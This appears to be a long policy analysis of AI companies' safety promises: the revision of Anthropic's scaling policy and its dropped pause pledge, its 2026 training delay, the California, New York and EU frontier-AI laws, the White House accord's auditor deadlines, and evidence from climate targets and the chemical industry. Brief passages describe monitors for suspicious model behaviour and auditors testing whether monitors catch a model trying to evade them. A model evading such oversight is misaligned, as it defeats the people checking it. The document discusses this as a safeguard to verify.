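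The same version clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 had referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and some readers took this to mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. Researchers who were short of computing power, for example, could become twice as productive without doubling that pace.

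Version 3.2, on 29 April, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and the company must brief it regularly. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed later in the year. None of these versions restored the pause pledge. In November the policy still separated Anthropic's own plans from its stricter advice for the industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

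### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before any model required it to pause, so it did not train or release a model in violation of the pledge. The policy had always allowed for revisions, and Karnofsky adds that Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Based on the policy's wording alone, his argument is the stronger one.

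The complaint that Anthropic misled people is harder to answer. Habryka's account of what employees told him is one person's memory, but Williams and Freund, who largely agree with the company's reasons for the change, similarly say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. Karnofsky concedes that this impression was easy to get. A footnote is a poor defence for a company that knows people think it has promised more than it has and benefits from their mistake.

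How much Anthropic benefited from the pledge depends on what people did because of it. Critics say it led some people to take jobs there, and the company's chief executive has indirectly supported this claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice". He asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down, and believes this makes those companies more interested in it.

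He doesn't say how often the practice was the pause pledge. But the Responsible Scaling Policy was Anthropic's best-known safety practice for much of this time, so it would be surprising if nobody had counted it in the company's favour. A company that recruits people by advertising its practices can't easily claim that nobody relied on them.

Resignations are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its share listing. Some of them argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. People could make that complaint about the company's direction whether or not they had ever believed in the pledge.

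The best evidence that people relied on the pledge would be something written before February 2026, such as a recruit's email giving the pledge as a reason for accepting a job. The public argument has mostly drawn on people's memories. Some people probably made decisions because of the pledge, but there is no good basis for estimating how many, or whether they would have decided differently had they read the escape clause.

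Anthropic has lost some trust because of the change. Williams and Freund expect some people to have less confidence in the new commitments because of what happened to the old ones, and think the company can regain that trust only by carrying out the new policy.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

By November 2026 Anthropic had reached a point where its old policy would have been much stricter than the new one. Version 3 sets the threshold for automated research at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which was the higher of the two thresholds in the old policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have needed to protect its models from state hackers once it reached that threshold. Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without a pause that might last years.

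In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. At that rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years used to. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

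Zinner then turns to the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing, in which the company told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim to have observed the doubling in its current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says with some uncertainty that that model does not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

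This looks like a success for Karnofsky's idea of separating the assessment from the penalty. Under the new policy, Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, when it could have waited for better evidence.

But Anthropic made the declaration in a document governed by securities law. A company can be sued for concealing an important risk from investors, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to insist on disclosure. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, which would have made silence awkward. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The new policy removed a reason to deny having met the threshold, but the timing suggests that Anthropic's lawyers and METR did more to prompt the admission.

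Under the policy, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to pursue its Roadmap goals, which include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It does not require the company to slow down. Outsiders also cannot easily check the decision, because Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts for future models, which it said was to avoid helping other developers speed up.

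### Slowing down without a pledge

Anthropic had been moving towards a slowdown for some months. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and promised to study how this could work. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had come to this view partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer.

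The September essay proposed three steps. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The other two depended on governments and rival companies. A month later, Anthropic told investors much the same in its prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

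Anthropic did restrict some releases. On 9 November it launched one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic was thus limiting access partly because of cyber risks, which it had removed from its policy in February.

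Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced several further measures:

- Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, so customers may not notice the effect for some time.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which had already made some launches late.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior leaders in model development.
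- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might become longer.

Amodei said that Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve the security of the new model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic had decided that both needed to meet a higher standard before it trained the next generation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said no security incident, or credible fear of one, had led to the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

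The delay closely resembles what the old pledge required: Anthropic judged its protections inadequate for the next model and put off training until they were better. But Anthropic itself chose when to delay, what standard its protections had to meet and how long to wait.

### What six weeks is worth

Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a delay of that length would use up nearly half its lead.

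Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, measures the pretraining delay by how long it would postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, which Lifland works on, models how quickly AI might take over AI research. Its model suggests a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay, so it can presumably start the training run in January with better methods and recover much of the lost time.

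In the same model, the 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei would like the law to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they depend on assumptions that many people would dispute. The comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than the figures.

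Both men can be right about the six weeks. A company may lose much of its lead over rivals by delaying and still barely change when somebody builds a dangerous model. Lifland's figure also doesn't measure the main benefit Amodei claimed. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing else. Outsiders will need to see what has changed by January to know whether Anthropic used the time this way.

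Some readers doubted that Anthropic was giving anything up. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a short LessWrong post, Archimedes asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining some models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that faking a pause would be such a serious deception that some employee would expose it.

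That is a reasonable answer to an outright lie, but a company can describe a convenient gap in its schedule as a sacrifice without anyone lying. The staff moves are harder to explain away, because taking well over 100 technical people, including senior ones, off model development is expensive, and many colleagues would notice if it hadn't happened. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic would also be well placed to check how the company uses its computing power in those weeks.

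### Investors and critics

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The offering raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Hermle and Leicht had argued that investors would be reluctant to support a company that held back its products. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

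This is weak evidence against the simplest version of their argument. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, and Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in breaking encryption. Investors may also have thought that a six-week delay was a cheap way to reduce the chance of a theft or an accident. Hermle and Leicht's prediction was about restraint that costs investors a lot of money, and this delay didn't appear to.

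Anthropic could also afford the 14-day delay. Mowshowitz calculates from the October prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A delay of two weeks fits that plan, but a much longer one might not, and shareholders may then be less relaxed.

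On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also put pressure on Anthropic by publishing a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause pledge. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Center for AI Safety, November 2026).

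The next day, as Anthropic's shares started trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety, spoke to them.

Anthropic announced the delay twelve days after the statement, but the timing doesn't show that the statement caused the delay. Some of the measures clearly began earlier, since Amodei says that the first staff had moved "in recent months", and the training run that Anthropic postponed had been due to start in November. The critics may have affected how Anthropic presented the delay, or how much it announced at once. Any influence they had came partly from the old pledge, because they could point to a written promise that the company had withdrawn. People who favour early promises could fairly count this as a lasting benefit of the pledge.

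### Would the old pledge have done more?

If Anthropic had kept the pledge, on paper it would have faced a pause far longer than six weeks. By its own account, it had reached the threshold at which it once promised protection against state hackers, and it had not yet achieved that protection. But it could almost certainly have used the broader escape clause, because OpenAI and Google were at or near the same level and neither had promised to keep out state hackers before continuing. The clause would have allowed Anthropic to continue if it made a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

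Anthropic did something close to that in November. It carried on with most of its work and published proposals for a federal law. It also delayed a training run, which the escape clause would not have required. So the company quite possibly held back a little more without the pledge than it would have with it. This supports Karnofsky's view that the pledge would never have made a leading company pause for long.

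Anthropic's delay doesn't show that pledges are unnecessary, because the company delayed its model under fairly easy conditions. It was at or near the front of the field, it had plenty of money, and OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn. Another commenter on LessWrong, RogerDearnaley, suggested that Chinese companies were also falling further behind, partly because American companies had made it harder for them to learn from the outputs of American models. A pledge is meant for harder times, when a rival is about to overtake the company and it badly needs a new product, and nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do in that situation without a pledge.

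Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical about relying on Anthropic's judgement. He accepts that it sometimes does the right thing against its short-term interests, but says that it doesn't always, and that outsiders can't always tell when it was forced to act. He also thinks the standard Anthropic wants others to match is still far too low. In his reading of the prospectus, the founders will largely control the company as long as enough of them stay, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So the January decision on whether to extend the delay will mostly be theirs.

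The same people had this discretion under the old policy, since they could invoke the escape clause or rewrite the text. But a rival, an official or a job applicant could read that policy, form a rough expectation of what Anthropic should do, and complain if it did something else. Nobody could have predicted the delay of November 2026 from the policy in force that month, and Anthropic will break no rule if it starts training in January with security that its critics consider inadequate.

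Lifland wants much more than the pledge or the delay. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. That statement is now the closest thing Anthropic has to a pause pledge, and it includes no threshold or test.

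Amodei asks for a more definite rule for the whole industry. One of his five proposals to Congress would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic made nearly the same promise for itself in 2023, but this rule would apply to every company and the government would enforce it.

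## What changes when a promise has legal force or a fixed date

Amodei wants Congress to make every company match its safeguards to its models' abilities. Existing laws in California, New York and the European Union are more modest. They let each company write most of its own safety framework, then legally require the company to follow it. These laws provide some early evidence of how companies behave once breaking such a promise is illegal.

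### How a framework becomes a duty

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.

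The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using models inside the company. But the law sets no thresholds and requires no particular safeguard, so a company can comply with much of it by accurately describing a weak approach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after California's SB 53. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One remaining difference is that the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which a very thin framework might fail to do. A new office in the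 state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules, including extra reporting requirements. No California agency has such broad power under SB 53.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks they pose. The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can do this. A company that signs the code promises to adopt a framework, carry it out and send it to the Commission's AI Office. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code requires more than either American law, since signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and hold back a model that exceeds that limit, though they still choose the limit themselves.

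| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries where they help to assess or reduce risk; full versions go to the AI Office |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
| How it can change the framework | Freely, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | As in California | Freely, but it must record its reasons and inform the AI Office |
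| Who enforces | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties under the Act since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

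None of these rules stops a company from weakening its framework. California and New York give companies 30 days after a change to explain it, so a company could weaken its framework and release a model the next day, before explaining the change.

The American penalties are also very small for companies of this size. When Gallagher wrote about them, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York had originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At the same revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. Even that wouldn't make the hypothetical company described earlier wait for its safeguard, because waiting would cost it $900 million and amending its promise only $100 million.

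Legal force also helps employees who want to report a company for breaking its own framework, because the breach is now illegal. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to tell the Attorney General about a violation. If such a report contributes to the company punishing one of them, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

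Disclosure pledges probably gain the most from legal force. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. Google said its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was late because the release was "experimental", a category the law does not exempt. The law does exempt sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but Google would struggle to describe a release to the general public that way.

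The law would have helped less with Google's Deep Think update. It requires a company to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the company decides which modifications are substantial, as described in its own framework.

### Enforcement so far

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project's complaint about the model could have led to the first case under the law, but only the Attorney General can bring one, and no lawsuit or penalty over the model is publicly known.

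OpenAI argued that its own wording was ambiguous. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, but it makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A court might accept OpenAI's reading. If it preferred the critics' reading, OpenAI's honesty would not excuse the violation, though it might reduce the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity. Until somebody brings a case, OpenAI in practice decides what its own rule means, much as it did when the framework was voluntary.

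New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its Attorney General, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The new state office has opened a register, which large developers must join by 1 January.

The federal government may override the state laws. President Trump has signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a light national standard, and DWT warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. A draft federal bill in June would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Gallagher notes that the White House's recommendations to Congress in March contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks.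 If Congress followed them, American companies' frameworks would become voluntary again, except where they also had to satisfy the EU.

The states have kept legislating so far, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Some researchers who are wary of heavy regulation also support compulsory transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

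### Did Anthropic promise less?

Sceptics predicted that companies would promise less once their promises had legal force. Anthropic supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

Gallagher says the compliance document sets out risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The RSP of the time was much more definite, since it tied the ASL-3 protections to the weapons threshold and still contained the pause pledge. On Gallagher's account, a reader of the compliance document alone would learn the model's tier but not what Anthropic had to do about it.

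Gallagher works for a group that campaigns on this issue, and there is a more innocent explanation for the second document. SB 53 covers subjects that a company might not want in its voluntary policy. For example, its definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight. Anthropic dropped all of these from the RSP in February 2026. Anthropic's legal duty therefore covers a wider range of dangers than its voluntary policy, even if the law requires less action on each.

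There is little sign that SB 53 made Anthropic promise less overall. The company weakened the RSP two months after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had been pressing for a redesign since February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the bill, and his reasons were unrelated to it. The law seems to have changed which document contains Anthropic's strongest promises.

OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, three months after The Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53. The timing may be a coincidence, since OpenAI's new document also covers its European duties. Two of the leading developers now each have one document for the law and another for their wider safety practices. A fine of $1 million is too small to explain this, so they may be more worried about the damage to their reputations if a court found that they had broken a safety law.

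Dividing its promises this way may protect a company less than it expects, because SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, including statements in a voluntary policy. If Anthropic had secretly switched off its weapons filters while the RSP described them as running, the Attorney General could sue it over that statement. The ban is less useful against a promise about the future, because a company can make one honestly and later abandon it.

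The law also makes some companies promise more. A large developer must now publish a framework, and one that did so six months late, as xAI did after the Seoul summit, would risk a penalty. If companies expand their compliance documents in January to satisfy the words "in detail" in New York's law, that would be further evidence that lawmakers can get fuller promises by asking for them.

### Liability for misleading promises

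A company that makes a misleading safety promise can also face legal action under much older laws. American consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it nationally, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices.

Habryka compared Anthropic's pledge to a website's privacy policy, and the FTC has dealt with a case similar to his example. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, had promised not to share customers' personal information. It rented the information to marketers, then rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC objected both to the broken promise and to Gateway applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

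This law is harder to apply to a pause pledge. Few people subscribe to a chatbot because its maker has promised to stop training under certain conditions, and a subscriber loses nothing obvious when the company withdraws the promise. The FTC could more easily act on a false claim about how a company protects its customers' data.

Investors have a stronger interest in a pause pledge, since a pause would reduce the company's revenue. Under American securities law, a company can be liable for false statements and half-truths about matters a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors who sue over a prospectus generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

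Suppose a company tells investors that it will never release a model without a certain safeguard, while its executives are already planning to release one without it. If the share price falls when the truth comes out, investors may well have a legal case. Their case would be much weaker if the company had meant the promise when it made it and promptly announced that it had changed its mind. The law gives a company a good reason to withdraw a pledge as soon as its leaders stop intending to keep it. Williams and Freund would welcome the honesty, but the law does nothing to make the company keep the pledge.

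A careful lawyer might advise the company to use vaguer words from the start, because American courts often treat general statements of good intent as too vague for investors to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive was violating it. The court regarded such a code as aspirational.

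A company can reduce its legal risk further by saying nothing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that pure silence, unlike a half-truth, does not violate the main rule against misleading investors. Other rules require companies to disclose certain risks, which is one reason Anthropic told investors about its research threshold. But no general rule requires a company to say what it would do if its safeguards weren't ready.

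A lawyer reviewing the promise "we will not train this model until the safeguard is ready" may want to change "will not" to "aim not to", add an exception for competition, or delete the sentence. Each change reduces the company's legal risk but tells outsiders less about what it will do. This advice will be most persuasive when the company doesn't yet know how to build the safeguard, because a firm promise that a company has no means of keeping is the easiest kind to attack as misleading. Legal liability therefore encourages companies to promise what they can already do, and discourages the ambitious promises that METR and Anthropic hoped would make companies build the safeguards they lacked.

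### Deadlines for the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino, and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he describes the accord as "almost like a constitution". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

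The signed accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted some. The table lists these dates, based on Stan, with the evidence an outsider could ask for.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of its head and the size of its staff |
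| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the terms of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, if the company will publish them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The date of the meeting |

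The board review is the weakest of these. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, in which the companies agree to form the team and hire the auditor but only "will aim to" have the committee meet. The meeting is the easiest item to arrange, since a company needs no new science or staff to convene some of its directors.

The companies must also hire their auditors a month before they are required to have standards for the auditors to apply. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined these areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site Semafor. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before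 anyone has settled what the auditor will check.

No agency will fine a company for missing a date. But Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the FTC helps lead the task force. The chairman will therefore know exactly what the companies have promised, and the FTC can act against deceptive claims, although there is no sign that it plans to use its powers this way.

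### Are there auditors to hire?

Who could audit these commitments depends on what the companies want checked. An ordinary auditing firm could check that a safety team exists, that its staff looked at the alerts and that somebody fixed the problems they found. Anthropic already has an outside party check each year whether it has followed its main procedures.

The accord goes further than this because it requires the auditor to assess whether the controls work. To judge whether a company's monitors would catch a model trying to evade them, an auditor needs people who can attack both the model and the monitors, and enough access to do it. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have some of these skills, but they have mostly examined particular models or reports. Gallagher mentions a newer body, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which is only beginning to build what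 such audits need. As recently as July, Anthropic did not think any well-established organisation could do this kind of work.

Six of the world's largest AI developers have four weeks to find auditors. They can probably all name one by 31 December, but it is much less likely that there are six auditors who could do the whole job, and any good ones will have more work than they can handle.

Illinois allowed much more time. In July 2026 its governor signed a law that requires large developers to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The EU's code instead makes an exception for companies that search early for qualified outside evaluators and can't find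 any.

The Illinois timetable is probably better for quality, because new auditing firms will have almost 18 months to recruit people and develop methods, and they know the law will require customers to hire them. The accord may get some auditors inside the companies a year sooner, which matters when models are improving this quickly. The accord would work better if the companies treated the December appointments as a start and published what each auditor could not check.

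### What a date adds

Before 3 December, it would have been hard to show that a company had broken the accord. If it had hired no auditor by the following summer, it could have said it was still looking for one.

OpenAI's superalignment pledge had a similar weakness because it set no schedule. The companies at Seoul, however, had agreed on a date, so xAI's framework was clearly late.

A shared deadline can also help outsiders tell whether a company that breaks a promise was unable or unwilling to keep it. If five of six companies have hired an auditor by 31 December, the sixth will struggle to argue that none were available. If all six miss the deadline, a shortage of auditors becomes a more plausible explanation, though all six might have been reluctant.

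Fixed dates work best for actions whose completion is easy to date, such as hiring somebody or holding a meeting, but they can encourage companies to do these things badly, as Anthropic found with its quarterly tests. In January, a company that has hired a poor auditor on time will have kept its promise under the accord, while one still negotiating with a better auditor will have missed the deadline.

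## Evidence from climate targets, chemical safety and research on goals

AI companies have been making safety promises for only about three years, and few have yet faced a situation where keeping one would be ruinously expensive. Companies in older industries have made similar promises for decades, so researchers have been able to count how many they kept. Psychologists have also run experiments to test whether people do more when they set themselves hard goals, and whether announcing those goals helps.

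### Climate targets for 2020

During the 2010s many large companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined the outcomes of these targets at 1,041 companies that reported to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

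- 633 companies (61%) met their target.
- 88 (8%) reported on it to the end and missed it.
- 320 (31%) stopped reporting on it before the end without having met it.

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its old climate target in its financial statements. It had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

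Some companies may have dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one, but 63% of the abandoned targets that Jiang and colleagues could check against published emissions would have been missed. If that share held for all 320 companies, about 200 more missed their targets, and the true failure rate was around 28%.

The press covered only three of the 88 open failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. The researchers found no significant fall in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings after a company missed its target. Announcing the target, however, had improved the company's environmental ratings and media coverage. Critics of early AI safety promises also worried that a company gets the credit on the day it publishes.

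This mostly supports the sceptics of voluntary promises. It gives less support to the view that companies should promise only what they can deliver, because the more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. But the average target was a cut of about 24%, so the study provides little evidence about goals that may be unachievable, such as keeping out the most capable states.

In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, only 57% of companies met their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere. The difference came mainly from abandoned targets, which made up 34% of the total in the first group and 22% in the second. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure found it easier to let a target disappear than to miss it. A company in the invented example did much the same when it faced a fine for openly breaking its promise but could easily amend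 it. The researchers also suggest that companies may report their successes less accurately where nobody regulates the reports, which could explain the difference.

An AI company would find it harder to drop a promise unnoticed, because outside groups compare versions of the few safety frameworks that exist. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more press coverage of their emissions met more of their targets, although the coverage may not have been the cause. But a climate target has a number and a year, so researchers can calculate whether a company would have missed it even after the company stops mentioning it. Nobody can make that calculation for a promise about models that "significantly help" someone make a weapon.

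The study also can't show how much the targets achieved. The companies set them voluntarily and already had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, so some of the 633 might have cut their emissions as much without a target.

### Responsible Care

Researchers studying the American chemical industry could make a better comparison, between companies that had made a safety promise and companies that hadn't. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

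The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks work in much the same way.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used a public emissions register to follow 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry. The sample included 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

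Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and they did not improve faster after joining. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm but more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but the companies that began to improve faster after 1990 were mostly those outside the programme.

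King and Lenox think the programme worked partly as a "smoke screen". Before it existed, each company responded to public pressure in its own way, which helped outsiders tell the careful companies from the careless ones. Once they had all adopted the same codes, a careless company could point to its membership. King and Lenox acknowledge that their models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast plants improved, and that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

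Later studies had mixed results. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar non-member plants, using data from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, they found that membership greatly reduced accidents. The difference may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while ordinary pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI companies may likewise be quicker to keep promises to protect their model weights, which are worth billions to them, than promises that mainly protect other people.

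In October 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with "third-party verification". From the mid-2000s, the association required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. According to a federal report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. He thinks effective programmes usually combine impartial checks with some outside threat, such as government regulation.

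King's opinion is useful because he had been one of the programme's main critics, but it is not a measurement of what certification achieved. A certificate shows that a company has certain procedures and follows them. Showing that certification reduced pollution would require repeating the comparison with non-members for the years after it was introduced, and there is much less evidence for that period.

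Responsible Care is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the climate targets are, because it also shows how companies that had not made the promise behaved. The six companies that signed the White House accord have at least started by promising to hire outside auditors, a step that took the chemical industry well over a decade. But King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required chemical plants to publish their emissions. No similar register lists the dangerous things that each company's AI models have done or nearly done.

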